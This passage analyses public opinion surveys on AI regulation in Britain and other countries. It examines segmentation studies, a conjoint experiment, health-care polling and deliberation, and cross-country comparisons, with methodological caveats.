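National figures can hide sharp disagreements between groups. The UK Compass researchers looked for such groups among the 2,911 adults whom YouGov surveyed for them between 27 November and 19 December 2025. The sample included extra Black and Asian respondents and extra voters from marginal constituencies, and their answers were weighted down to compensate.

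Overall, 65% thought AI was developing too fast and 2% too slowly. The researchers used latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups according to patterns in their answers instead of their age or income. It produced six groups, which the researchers named:

| Group | Share of adults | Have used AI | Concerned about AI's future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market Optimists | 16% | 81% | 27% |
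| Hopeful Regulators | 13% | 83% | 46% |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 16% | 82% | 81% |
| Uncertain Middle | 11% | 44% | 62% |
| Alarmed Populists | 20% | 52% | 97% |
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 24% | 31% | 83% |

Market Optimists are two-thirds male and more likely than average to work in technology. Hopeful Regulators are also keen users of AI, but they want the state to set firm rules. Pragmatic Sceptics are the most middle-class group by occupation, and they use AI a lot but worry about how it will develop. A quarter of the Uncertain Middle can't say whether they are excited or concerned about AI. Almost no Alarmed Populists are excited about it, and 89% of them say it is moving too fast. Disengaged Traditionalists are mostly over 55 and have little to do with AI, though most are concerned about it.

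The researchers had some freedom in how they defined the groups. They started from groups they had found in California and split one in two because the result was easier to interpret. They also favour regulation and give advice on how to campaign for it, and a name like "Alarmed Populists" is not neutral. The six groups are better treated as a useful but rough summary than as distinct types of people.

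UK Compass disputes the idea that familiarity with AI reduces concern, because three groups have used AI at almost identical rates, yet concern among them ranges from 27% to 81%. This evidence is weaker than it looks. The groups were defined partly by their concern about AI, which would produce a calm group and a worried one in any population.

Comparing all users with all non-users is more informative. In the same survey, 31% of people who had used AI were excited about it, against 11% of those who hadn't, which agrees with the Tony Blair Institute's finding. Based on the table, roughly 64% of all users are concerned, compared with 77% of non-users, if users and non-users within each group are equally concerned.

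### Who leans towards restraint

Market Optimists come closest to wanting AI left alone. They are the only group in which a majority (54%) think the pace of development is about right, and 58% are excited about AI. They are more likely than most to think working people will benefit from it, and 71% would let the NHS share patient data. People with these beliefs expect a slowdown to deprive them of benefits and give them little protection.

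According to UK Compass, even this group overwhelmingly supports stronger government powers over AI. Across the whole sample, 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe and secure, while 10% preferred to rely on voluntary industry guidelines. That 10% is the survey's best estimate of how many people favour restraint when the question mentions no drawback to regulation. It is close to the 8% who chose free development in YouGov's trade-off question, though both samples came from YouGov's panel.

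In King's College London's survey, employers and students were the most inclined towards regulatory restraint. Among employers, 29% wanted AI companies left free to develop the technology, compared with 13% of the public. This is partly because employers rarely said they didn't know (5%, against 21% of the public), and the same share of both groups, 66%, wanted close regulation. The two groups differed much more over jobs. Employers split 48% to 47% between protecting jobs and encouraging growth, effectively a tie in a sample of 506. They stand to gain from using AI in their own firms, so they have a direct reason to resist rules on its adoption. That reason doesn't apply to rules on the companies that build AI, and such rules may even make AI safer to buy.

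Distrust of government doesn't seem to be why people lean towards restraint. Market Optimists trust the government to control AI more than any other group does, at 41%. Alarmed Populists nearly all want stronger laws, though only 3% of them trust the government to control AI. In the full sample, 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI and 85% wanted stronger laws, so at least 65% must have held both views. People who distrust the government and would therefore wait may not be typical. But UK Compass didn't ask when respondents wanted the laws, so some of the 65% may also prefer to wait.

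The groups also differ in how much pressure they might put on a government. In the year before the survey, 57% of Alarmed Populists and 53% of Pragmatic Sceptics had signed a petition, and about a quarter had contacted their MP. Among Market Optimists, 45% had taken no political action. Ministers who choose restraint are therefore siding with some of the least politically active people in the country. They may still feel safe, because the petitions could have been about any issue. When asked which issues mattered most, 29% of people chose the cost of living, 23% immigration and 17% the NHS, while the share choosing AI was in the low single digits.

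## Testing the preference with an experiment and a public deliberation

People who rarely think about an issue may answer questions about it without much conviction, and different wording or more information might change their answers. Researchers have tested both possibilities with AI regulation. Two political scientists in Sweden ran a conjoint experiment, which asks people to choose between packages whose features vary at random. The Health Foundation, a British health charity, combined a national poll with a public deliberation, in which a small group of people learned about AI in health care over several workshops and discussed how to regulate it.

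### Nine choices between two proposals

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025, 2,029 of them in the UK. Each person saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and had to pick one from each pair. Three pairs concerned AI in the workplace, three concerned policing and three concerned warfare. Every proposal had three features, and a computer chose between two versions of each at random:

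- It would strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it.
- It would regulate AI at either the national or the international level.

Suppose Denise, the payroll owner, has reached the workplace questions. Technology firms would develop Proposal 1, which aims for safety, and the government would develop Proposal 2, which aims for innovation. She wants safety and distrusts ministers, so she easily picks Proposal 1. In the next pair the developers are swapped, so she has to decide whether the aim or the developer matters more to her. Respondents made about 128,000 choices, and the random mixing of features lets researchers separate the effect of each one from the others. A single question about government regulation can't separate a wish for safety from distrust of the people who would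 provide it.

Before each set of three pairs, respondents read a short introduction to the benefits and risks of AI in that field. The workplace introduction mentioned productivity and economic growth as well as lost jobs. Respondents had therefore just read about AI's benefits when they made their choices, unlike respondents in most of the polls that campaigners cite.

### What a 12-point gap means

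Lundgren and Tallberg report their main results as marginal means. A marginal mean is the share of proposals with a given feature that respondents chose, averaged over every combination of the other features. Because respondents always chose one of two proposals, a feature that made no difference would have a marginal mean of 50%. Across the seven countries, respondents chose about 56% of the proposals that aimed at safety and 44% of those that aimed at innovation, a gap of 12.5 points before rounding. They preferred government authorities to technology firms by only three points, and international rules to national ones by the same amount.

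Many pairs contained two safety proposals. One had to be chosen and the other rejected, which pulls the marginal mean towards 50%. The 56% and 44% figures are therefore not the split between safety and innovation in pairs that compared the two directly.

The strength of that pull depends on how often it happened. Three features with two versions each make eight possible proposals. The survey software never paired a proposal with an identical one, so each proposal had seven possible rivals, and three of the seven shared its objective. If *w* is the share of direct contests that safety won, then

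marginal mean for safety = 3/7 × 0.5 + 4/7 × *w*

Setting the left side to 0.5625 gives a *w* of about 0.61, so respondents chose safety over innovation in about 61% of the pairs that set the two directly against each other. If the software had drawn every feature independently, half of all pairs would have had the same objective on both sides, and the same gap would imply 62.5%.

### The British results

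The UK's gap for safety was the widest of the seven countries and much wider than the average. The last column below applies the same conversion to each UK gap.

| Preference | Gap, seven countries | Gap, UK | Share of direct contests won, UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety over innovation | 12.5 points | 22.2 points | 69% |
| Government authorities over technology firms | 2.9 points | 5.2 points | 55% |
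| International over national rules | 2.9 points | 3.4 points | 53% |

A proposal's objective, whether it prioritised safety or innovation, mattered more to British respondents than the other two features combined. By these estimates, a safety proposal with the less popular version of both other features (from technology firms, at the national level) would beat a randomly chosen rival 57% of the time, while an innovation proposal with the more popular version of both would win 43%. The preference for government over firms is small but fits the polls on trust, in which people doubted both. The preference for international rules is only just distinguishable from chance, with a margin of error of 2.9 points.

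Most of the difference between safety's 69% win rate and the 78% to 8% majority for regulation in YouGov's poll comes from how the two results are calculated. Even if every respondent had always chosen safety, the pairs with matching objectives would have limited the gap between the marginal means to 57 points. A population with YouGov's 70-point lead for regulation, and with the undecided 14% choosing at random, would have produced a gap of 40 points, compared with the 22 points that Lundgren and Tallberg found.

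The two surveys also offered different options. YouGov's respondents could choose a less regulated industry, while every proposal in the experiment was a form of regulation. People who want rules could therefore still choose innovation in the experiment. Other participants may have cared more about who would write the rules or whether they would be international.

Some respondents were also careless. Across all countries, respondents picked whichever proposal came first 56% of the time, and 38% of the British sample failed an attention check that told them to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok" in a list of news sources. If everyone who failed the check had chosen at random, safety would have won about 82% of contests among those who passed. But Lundgren and Tallberg found only slightly stronger preferences among those who passed, so carelessness probably explains little of the difference from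 YouGov's result.

The 61% and 69% figures are shares of contests, not of people. Safety would win 69% of contests if 69% of Britons always chose it and the rest never did, but it would also win about that many if 39% always chose it and everyone else chose at random. The marginal means would be about the same in both cases, though a politician would have much more to fear from the first public.

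The ratings suggest that many respondents leaned towards safety when they had to choose but would have accepted either kind of proposal. After each choice, respondents rated both proposals from 1 ("strongly oppose") to 7 ("strongly support"). Across the seven countries, aiming at safety instead of innovation raised a proposal's rating by only 0.22 points, and innovation proposals still scored above the midpoint on average.

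That lean was at least consistent, with a gap of about 12 points for both the workplace and policing and 14 for warfare, and it didn't change significantly between the first set of questions and the last. By contrast, the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes found that opinions of AI varied widely from one use to another. People can evidently like one use and dislike another while wanting the rules for both to put safety first.

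### Perceived risk, knowledge and social position

Respondents who said before the experiment that they saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity for society favoured safety by a substantially wider margin. So did people who found the consequences of AI unpredictable or expected AI to affect them badly. The researchers randomised the proposals, not people's fears, so this doesn't prove that fear produces the preference. If it does, the growing worry that British pollsters found in 2026 will have made the preference stronger since the fieldwork. Left-right ideology made little difference, much as Sippy and colleagues found in their British data.

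Knowledge of AI also made little difference to this preference. About 3,270 people correctly answered all three factual questions about AI, including one that asked them to pick out Anthropic from a list of companies, and they favoured safety over innovation about as strongly as everyone else. The test was easy, and knowing what a deepfake is doesn't show expertise in regulation, but the result doesn't support the idea that people want caution because they know nothing about AI.

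Social position mattered more. Lundgren and Tallberg defined an elite as people with a high level of education, a high income and a managerial or professional job, and 1,632 respondents qualified. Their gap in favour of safety was 8.5 points smaller than among the 6,446 people with none of the three. Their preference for government over technology firms was 8.6 points stronger, so they weren't hostile to the state. Ministers, senior officials and company directors mostly come from this group, so they may underestimate how strongly other people put safety first.

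This finding is less secure than the main results. The researchers did not preregister this comparison, which pools all seven countries. China and India, where the preference for safety was weakest, supplied 29% of all respondents but 48% of those with high incomes. Some of the apparent difference between elites and other people may therefore be a difference between countries.

### What the proposals left out

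None of the proposals mentioned what people might lose by choosing safety, such as a pay rise or a better product, so people could assume that innovation would continue anyway. "AI harms" is also more vivid than "technological innovation" because it suggests victims, whereas innovation doesn't suggest anyone in particular. The introductions gave examples of benefits, which will have offset some of this.

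The proposals also had no dates, so Denise could choose safety nine times out of nine and still want Parliament to wait. The experiment is therefore good evidence about what people want rules to achieve, but it doesn't show whether they would accept a loss to get such rules or whether they want them soon.

The samples came from the survey company Dynata's opt-in online panels, with quotas for age, gender and education, and have the usual weakness of such panels. In addition, only 3% of the British sample, about 60 people, had a low level of education, and Dynata gave some respondents a weight of more than 16 to compensate. These uneven weights reduce the effective sample from 2,029 people to about 440. Despite this, the gap for safety has a margin of error of only 2.4 points, partly because each person made nine choices, and the unweighted results were similar.

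### Choosing between safeguards and speed in health care

Health care is a good subject for testing whether people would accept a drawback, since most adults know what it is like to wait for a test result. It was also a current policy question, because the MHRA, which regulates medicines and medical devices, set up an independent commission in September 2025 to advise it on rules for AI. The Health Foundation, a charity, was the commission's research partner. *The public’s views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) combines the charity's polling with the results of its deliberation.

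The Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026) gives the results of the main poll. The polling company Censuswide questioned 8,000 people in the UK aged 16 and over between 30 July and 1 October 2025. Most came from its online panel, but interviewers telephoned 240 people at risk of digital exclusion, such as older people on low incomes. Respondents saw pairs of statements and chose the more important one in each. These are four of the five pairs:

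| Safeguard | Chose it | Alternative | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lot of evidence that AI tools work | 72% | AI tools available quickly | 28% |
| Strict rules and regulations around AI | 71% | Encouraging companies to develop AI in the UK | 29% |
| A human checks the AI tool's outputs | 70% | Test results as quickly as possible | 30% |
| Always getting health advice from a person | 55% | Health advice as quickly as possible | 45% |

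The 71% for strict rules is close to the 69% of British contests that safety won in the conjoint experiment. This may be partly coincidence, since the subjects and questions differed. But in both cases people had to choose between two appealing options, without a "don't know" option, and about seven in ten choices were for the cautious one. The remaining three in ten is much larger than the 8% who chose free development in YouGov's poll.

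The UK Compass question on NHS records left doubt about whether people would still support caution if it meant losing a health benefit. The poll also reduces that doubt, since 70% put human checks ahead of fast test results. Support fell to 55% only when the safeguard was advice from a person. That choice involves convenience and human contact as much as safety, so people seem more committed to checking AI than to avoiding it.

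However, the statements didn't specify how much speed people would lose. A respondent might accept an extra day's wait for a doctor to check a scan but object to an extra month, and someone waiting for a cancer diagnosis might object to a week. Respondents were also asked which statement was more important, not which one they would give up, and the Health Foundation warns that real trade-offs are less clear-cut.

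An experiment within the poll gives firmer evidence about human checks. Half of the respondents read that health care staff would check an AI system's decisions, and the other half read that nobody was meant to check them. Among those told about the checks, 50% were happy for the NHS to use AI to choose their medicine or treatment and 35% were not. Support was markedly lower in the other group, most of all for diagnosis and treatment. Because the poll assigned the two versions at random, the lack of checks must have caused the difference.

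Censuswide's volunteers may differ from the public, but a survey with a better sample produced similar results. In December 2025, Ipsos surveyed 2,214 adults from its probability panel. According to the report of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, respondents' priorities for regulation were patient safety, accountability and explainability, and they put less emphasis on innovation, speed or economic benefit.

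### Workshops in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff

Most of these respondents had only seconds to consider each question. For the deliberation, Ipsos recruited a small group that broadly resembled the UK population and held three workshops with them in March and April 2026. The commission counts 75 participants, while Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* gives 78. Thornton and colleagues call the exercise UK-wide, but the in-person sessions took place in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff, with none in Scotland or Northern Ireland.

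Experts briefed the participants, who then worked through real examples of AI in health care and different ways of regulating it. The organisers asked them what regulation should mainly aim for; how to trade off outcomes such as accuracy, speed and equity; what makes a regulatory approach trustworthy; and which safeguards would give the public confidence.

Accuracy was participants' highest priority. They generally expected an AI tool to be at least as good as the relevant clinician would be with enough time in a real-world setting, so a tool could outperform a rushed doctor on a busy ward and still fall short. Participants also wanted human oversight, especially of diagnosis, and mostly saw AI as a support for clinicians rather than a replacement.

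Participants put safety before speed. They valued speed as a way to reduce waiting times, but treated it as a secondary benefit that should come only once accuracy and oversight were assured. They accepted lighter requirements for low-risk tools, such as those for administrative work, provided that robust oversight remained for all uses. They also wanted regulators to keep monitoring tools after release and to be able to step in when problems appeared.

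The British participants had more time and information than the Australian focus groups and, unlike most people in those groups, could describe what a "balanced" approach would look like: strict tests for a tool that reads scans, a quicker route for one that books appointments, and continued monitoring of both. The polls could not have shown this. People who choose "balance" in a poll may not have a policy in mind, but they seem able to work one out.

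The cautious view also came up among people whom general surveys often miss. National Voices, a coalition of health charities, ran online workshops for the commission with 26 young people, unpaid carers and people with learning disabilities. The participants supported innovation in principle but consistently put safety first. The carers disagreed among themselves about how much speed to give up for reassurance.

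Deliberation has weaknesses that polling doesn't. Even a random sample of 75 people would have a margin of error of about 11 points, so it would be a mistake to convert the participants' conclusions into a percentage of the public. People who agree to attend three workshops are probably more interested in the subject than most. Their conclusions also depend heavily on which experts speak and which examples the organisers choose, and a confident participant can sway others at the table. Members of the commission, who would advise on policy, helped to design the research and were invited to watch the in-person discussions. This let them hear the arguments directly, but the participants may have spoken differently with them in the room.

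### Whether views changed

The commission and Ipsos report what participants concluded but don't compare it with what they thought at the start, so readers can't tell how many changed their minds. Participants may have wanted safety first throughout, or some may have moved from wanting AI banned from hospitals to accepting it with conditions while others became more worried.

Researchers can measure this by surveying people before and after they deliberate, along with a similar group who don't take part. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an American exercise in October 2025 that compared 202 participants from across the country with control groups. Control groups matter because opinions can change for reasons other than the deliberation. If news had broken between the British workshops that an AI system had harmed a patient, participants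 might have become more cautious whatever the experts told them.

The limited evidence suggests that information doesn't overturn the preference for safeguards. The participants' conclusions after three workshops match what most people told Censuswide without any preparation. In the conjoint experiment, knowing more about AI made little difference to the preference for safety. In the Health Foundation's annual polls, the share of people who said they knew at least something about how the NHS uses technology rose from 50% in 2023 to 55% in 2025, but willingness to accept particular uses, such as robot-assisted surgery, hardly changed. These comparisons are indirect, and the last relies on people's own estimates of their knowledge.

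Closer experience may have more effect on attitudes to AI itself. The Health Foundation also surveyed about 2,000 NHS staff, and 80% supported using AI for patient care, compared with 54% of the public. Some staff will have seen it work, and they may also expect it to ease their workload or know more about the existing checks on it.

### From health care to other kinds of AI

Health care is in one way a hard test of the preference for caution, because the benefits of speed are unusually clear to people. If 70% put human checks ahead of quick test results, they seem unlikely to care more about getting the next chatbot a few months sooner. But medical errors are also unusually frightening, and people are used to drugs being tested before patients take them, so they may favour caution more readily in health care than they would with office software.

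People's priorities change with the subject. Few people put accuracy first when the Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing institutes asked about AI decisions in general. In the Health Foundation's poll, accuracy and explanations tied at 50% each, and in the workshops accuracy came first. The questions differed, but it makes sense that a patient would care most about a correct diagnosis, while someone refused a loan would also want to know why.

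The institutions differ as well. The MHRA already regulates AI systems with a medical purpose as medical devices, so the participants were discussing how to improve an existing system, with a regulator most people would expect to have a role. Their conclusions don't show whether the public wants a new law for AI in general, or wants it this year. The four questions also didn't address the risk of losing access to American models.

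The commission also invited anyone interested to send in their views, and received 761 responses. Among patients and members of the public, 77% called the current rules for medical AI too loose or somewhat loose, while 65% of industry respondents called them too restrictive or somewhat restrictive. These people chose to respond, so the figures don't represent either group as a whole, but they give an idea of how different the advice to ministers might be if it came mainly from companies.

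Stricter rules for riskier uses is the idea most likely to apply in other fields. It resembles the 2023 white paper's plan and has the same difficulty with frontier models. The participants were thinking of separate products, but one general-purpose model may both book appointments and assess possible cancers, so a regulator would have to decide whether to judge the model by its safest use or its most dangerous one.

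## Comparing Britain with other countries

British support for regulating AI is very high by international standards. YouGov also put its trade-off question to people in other countries, and English and colleagues give figures for six countries, including Britain. Majorities in all six chose regulation, and Britain's was the largest.

Countries may differ in how willing people are to pick a side, as well as in which side they pick, so the last column of the table includes only people who chose one of the two options.

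| Country | Regulation | Free development | Neither | Regulation, among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 78% | 8% | 14% | 91% |
| Australia | 76% | 10% | 14% | 88% |
| Spain | 73% | 16% | 11% | 82% |
| United States | 71% | 14% | 15% | 84% |
| Germany | 59% | 19% | 22% | 76% |
| Romania | 55% | 20% | 25% | 73% |

For Germany, the calculation is 59 ÷ (59 + 19), or 76%. Leaving out the undecided narrows Britain's lead over Germany from 19 points to 15, a drop of about a fifth, and its lead over Romania from 23 points to 17, a drop of about a quarter. Britain's lead over Spain grows from five points to nine, because few Spaniards were undecided.

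The gap between these countries therefore comes mostly from differences in opinion, rather than in how many people were undecided. Among people who took a side, about one in eleven Britons preferred free development, compared with about one in four Germans and Romanians.

This way of counting assumes that undecided people would eventually divide like everyone else. They might not, but it would take a very unusual split for German support to match British support. At least 19 of the 22 undecided percentage points in Germany would have to go to regulation, and no more than three of the 14 in Britain. With one or two thousand respondents per country, however, chance could easily produce the smaller gaps, such as Britain's two-point lead over Australia or Spain's over the United States.

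### Rules in force and rules that don't exist

YouGov's question meant different things in different countries because their AI laws differed. By late 2025, the European Union's AI Act had been law for more than a year. Its first bans had applied since February, and its duties on developers of general-purpose models since August. Britain, Australia and the United States had no comparable national law.

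YouGov could count a British and a German respondent on opposite sides even if they want the same policy. Both might want a law that makes developers test their most powerful models, and nothing stricter. The British respondent would choose regulation because Britain has no such law, while the German respondent would choose free development if she thought the EU's AI Act already required the testing.

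Some evidence suggests that this happened in Germany. On YouGov's question about enforcing technology rules at the risk of annoying Donald Trump, Germans chose enforcement by 64% to 11%. Among those who took a side, 85% of Germans chose enforcement, only four points below Britain's 89%. Rules must exist before they can be enforced, so Britons and Germans had a more similar starting point on this question, and they gave more similar answers. Dislike of Trump may have raised the German figure more than the British one. Romanians still look different, with 43% for enforcement and 29% for a softer approach.

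Other evidence suggests that Germans are not satisfied with the law they have. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of Germans who thought current laws adequate to make AI safe fell from 41% in late 2022 to 31% two years later. The AI Act became law between the two surveys, but many Germans may not have known what was in it, since the researchers found low awareness of AI laws generally.

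People can also think today's laws are inadequate and still believe that someone competent is dealing with the problem. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a report for the American polling and research organisation Pew Research Center, found that in early 2025, 71% of Germans trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively.

Spain is the main reason to doubt that the AI Act explains the differences between countries. Spaniards live under the same Act as Germans, and 61% of them trust the EU to regulate AI, yet 73% chose regulation. People who want a law aren't necessarily satisfied once they have one. In YouGov's surveys, 63% of the French thought social media regulation was too relaxed, although the EU already had a law on it, compared with 61% of Britons.

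Spain also shows that people can like AI and want it regulated. In August 2025, 49% of Spaniards told YouGov that the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, and only 18% thought the opposite. If the same people had answered the trade-off question, at least 22% would have both said the benefits outweighed the risks and chosen regulation. They may see no tension between the two.

But enthusiasm for AI doesn't always go with strong support for regulation. Romanians were almost as positive as Spaniards about AI's effect on society, yet Romania had the smallest majority in favour of regulation. The two countries therefore support different predictions about whether British demand for rules would fall if the public warmed to AI.

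### Are English-speaking countries more nervous?

Large majorities in Britain, Australia and the United States supported regulation, and pollsters often describe English-speaking countries as unusually anxious about AI. Ipsos' *The British reserve* puts Britain in an anxious group with the United States, Canada, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand. It draws on the 2026 edition of the Ipsos AI Monitor, an online survey in 32 countries. In Britain, 62% said products and services using AI made them nervous and 29% said they were excited by them, compared with 32-country averages of 50% and 51%. The share of Britons who were excited had fallen by eight points in a year.

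English and colleagues saw a similar pattern in YouGov's data. They suggested that opinion in English-speaking countries might be an early warning for the EU, on the theory that social changes often reach continental Europe a few years later. A handful of polls is weak evidence for this suggestion.

Poushter and colleagues' data allow a better test because they cover 25 countries and don't depend mainly on volunteers from online panels. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April 2025, by telephone in 13 countries including Britain, face to face in ten others, and through an online probability panel in Australia. In the United States, it used its own probability panel. People said whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited.

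In the UK, 39% of people were more concerned than excited about AI, 13% were more excited than concerned, and 46% felt both equally. The share who were more concerned was 50% in the United States, 49% in Australia and 45% in Canada. These four English-speaking countries average 46%, compared with 33% for the 12 other wealthy countries in the survey.

The claim doesn't hold as a rule about individual countries. Italy had the same share of mainly concerned people as the United States, and Brazil (48%) and Greece (47%) came close. Britain was level with Spain and Argentina. The language itself can't be the cause either, because English is an official language in India, Nigeria, South Africa and Kenya, where between 19% and 31% were mainly concerned.

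The choice of survey also changes which English-speaking countries look worried. YouGov's net score was the share who thought AI had been good for society minus the share who thought it had been bad. Britain and the United States both scored −23, but Canada scored −2, and France (−13) was slightly more negative than Australia (−10). On economic growth, the French were more negative than respondents in any other country surveyed.

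Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, with funding from the consultancy KPMG, surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, with at least 1,001 in each. Britain looks close to average on two of the survey's measures. techUK's *The age of AI is Here, but levels of trust are low* (2025) reports that 42% of the 1,029 British respondents were willing to trust AI. That is low, but the average for advanced economies was 39%. KPMG (2025) also reported that 72% of the UK public were unsure whether they could trust online content, against 70% across all 47 countries.

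English-speaking countries are more clearly alike in their attitudes to big technology companies. Gillespie and colleagues asked how much confidence people had in these companies to develop and use AI in the public's interest. Of the eight advanced economies they single out for low confidence, five are English-speaking (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and the others are France, Sweden and Denmark. Low confidence may help to explain why Britons are keener on regulation than Americans even though fewer Britons are mainly worried about AI. It can't be the whole explanation, because Americans distrust the companies too.

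### Safety and innovation in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment compares what people in different countries want AI rules to achieve. It includes India and China, which YouGov's trade-off question did not cover. The table shows each country's average support for regulating AI, on a scale from 1 to 7, and the preferences people showed when choosing between proposals.

| Country | Support for regulation | Safety over innovation | Preferred authors of the rules | Preferred level |
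|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | Not statistically significant | Government | National |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Strong | Government | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Strong | Government | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Strong | Government | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Weaker | Technology firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Weaker | No clear preference | International |
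| India | 4.77 | Modest | No clear preference | International |

Germany was among the strongest supporters of safety, which is surprising because YouGov had found Germans much less keen than Britons on regulation in the same season. The two results are consistent if Germans want safe AI as much as other people do but are less convinced that it requires more rules. Every proposal in the experiment was a form of regulation, so a German who thought the AI Act sufficient could still say what such rules should aim to achieve. Germans' support for safety is probably the best reason to doubt that the German 59% shows a relaxed attitude to AI risk.

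India and China were the exceptions on safety. Lundgren and Tallberg think this is probably because people there associate technology with rising living standards. That is plausible, since an Indian graduate whose family went from village life to a software job in one generation may see more to lose from a slowdown than a British pensioner does.

But the Indian result may be weaker than it looks, because 53% of Indian respondents failed the attention check, compared with 38% of Britons. If everyone who failed had chosen at random, Britain's 22-point gap for safety would imply a gap of about 36 points among Britons who passed (22.2 ÷ 0.617). Indians with the same views would then have shown a gap of only about 17 points (36 × 0.474). The real effect of inattention must be smaller, since restricting the analysis to people who passed made little difference.

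Inattention can't explain the weak preference for safety in China, where only 31% of respondents failed the attention check. The preference was among the weakest in the seven countries and narrowly missed statistical significance. It became significant when the researchers dropped the survey weights, so saying that Chinese respondents had no preference would overstate the finding.

These differences matter to a British argument about competition, since ministers and pollsters often name China as the rival that would benefit if Britain slowed down. The Chinese public seems less insistent on safety than the British public. But Americans, whose companies lead the industry, wanted safety first, and 71% of them chose regulation over free development in YouGov's poll. The Chinese and American publics were both less supportive of international rules than the British public, so British support for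 a global agreement does not show how easily the government could get one.

### What can distort a comparison

Translation is the most obvious hazard. Gillespie and colleagues had one translator turn the English questionnaire into each language and a separate translator turn it back, so that the team could compare the result with the original. This procedure, called back-translation, is better at catching changes in a question's meaning than changes in its strength. "Concerned", for example, can mean anything from slightly uneasy to very worried, and a translator may have to choose between a milder word and a stronger one. People in Britain, the United States and Australia can answer the same English words, which could explain a little of the similarity between their answers.

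Summarising a survey result can also change its meaning. The techUK article states that 80% of people in the UK believe AI regulation "is required to combat AI-generated misinformation". Gillespie and colleagues asked about regulation and misinformation separately. Across the 47 countries, 70% said AI needed regulation, and 88% agreed there should be laws to stop AI-generated misinformation from spreading. The British figure is ten points above average if it comes from the general question, but eight points below if it comes from the one about misinformation.

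People in different countries also use answer scales differently. Chinese respondents rated all of Lundgren and Tallberg's proposals higher than respondents elsewhere did, which the researchers attributed to a style of answering rather than greater enthusiasm. China's first place for general support in the table may have the same cause, because that question used a seven-point agreement scale. Asking respondents to choose between two proposals avoids this problem.

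When a survey asks about two opposite feelings, subtracting one result from the other reduces the effect of acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, because acquiescence should raise both by a similar amount. In the Ipsos survey, 62% of Britons were nervous and 29% were excited, a difference of 33 points. The averages for all 32 countries were 50% and 51%, a difference of −1. Britain is 12 points above the average on nervousness alone, but 34 points above it on the difference. A British reluctance to agree with statements may have made Britain look calmer than it is.

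Online samples cause larger errors, especially in poorer countries. In an online survey, Gillespie and colleagues found that 92% of Indians used AI at least every few months. Poushter and colleagues interviewed Indians face to face only a few months later and found that fewer than half had heard even a little about AI. These findings can't both be true of India as a whole, and the online survey evidently reached the connected, educated part of the country.

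The same applies to other comparisons that rely on online panels. In Lundgren and Tallberg's Indian sample, 58% had a high level of education and 48% had a high income. Half of Gillespie and colleagues' respondents across the 47 countries had been to university. The researchers matched their samples to the population on age, gender and region, but not on education. They report that 57% of people in emerging economies trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. Some of that gap must come from comparing a fairly broad cross-section of Britons or Germans with a much narrower group of Indians or Nigerians.

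People in authoritarian states may also be careful about what they tell a stranger. Gillespie and colleagues found high confidence in the government's use of AI in Norway, Singapore, India, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and China. Unlike a Norwegian, a Chinese respondent who distrusts the government might hesitate to say so without knowing who will read the answer, and the survey can't distinguish confidence from caution. The same doubt applies to the conjoint experiment, where the preference for government over technology firms was largest in China. The experiment gives respondents a little protection, though, because a person who picks a technology firm's proposal could have picked it for its other features.

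Researchers can give respondents more privacy with a list experiment. They show half the sample three harmless statements and the other half the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I trust the government to control AI". People report only how many statements they agree with, not which ones. If the first group averages 1.5 and the second 2.1, about 60% agree with the sensitive statement.

A writer can present Britain as becoming more or less positive about AI by choosing which years to compare. The dates are easy to check but often ignored. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses Ipsos data to show that the share of Britons who thought AI had more benefits than drawbacks rose by five points between 2022 and 2025. Ipsos itself reports that the share fell from 46% in 2023 to 38% in 2026. Both findings are correct, but they cover different periods.

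Comparing countries across different years is even riskier. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* reports on Americans in June 2026, while Pew's British figures are from early 2025. Comparing the two would mix differences between the countries with more than a year of change.

Sometimes several of these hazards combine. In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, the Dutch used AI less than people in any other advanced economy, with 43% using it at least every few months. A year later, YouGov found 43% of the Dutch using it every *week* in their personal lives, the highest figure among the countries it compared. AI use was growing quickly, but in other countries too, so it's hard to believe that the Dutch overtook the Spanish, Americans and Canadians in a single year. Differences in the panels or questions must explain much of the contradiction.

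### How to read a cross-country chart

A few checks catch most of these problems:

1. Find the exact question and the answers that people could give.
2. Check how and when the pollster questioned people in each country.
3. Add up the percentages to see how many people gave no opinion, and recalculate without them.
4. Ignore differences that luck could explain, and any ranking that depends on them.
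5. Ask whether answering habits or political caution could produce what is left.

Poushter and colleagues chart how many people trust their own country to regulate AI, which looks like direct evidence on whether the public would welcome government action. The share who do is highest in India (89%) and lowest in Greece (22%). It is 70% in Germany, 57% in the UK and 44% in the United States.

The British figure is surprisingly high, given that in UK Compass's survey later the same year, 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI. The wording explains part of the conflict. Pew asked about trust in the respondent's *country* to regulate AI effectively, and a country includes its courts and regulators. Denise, the payroll owner, could have some trust in the UK because she thinks well of the data protection regulator, but none in ministers. The 57% also includes people with only "some"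 trust. For both reasons, it would be a mistake to quote the figure as confidence in the government.

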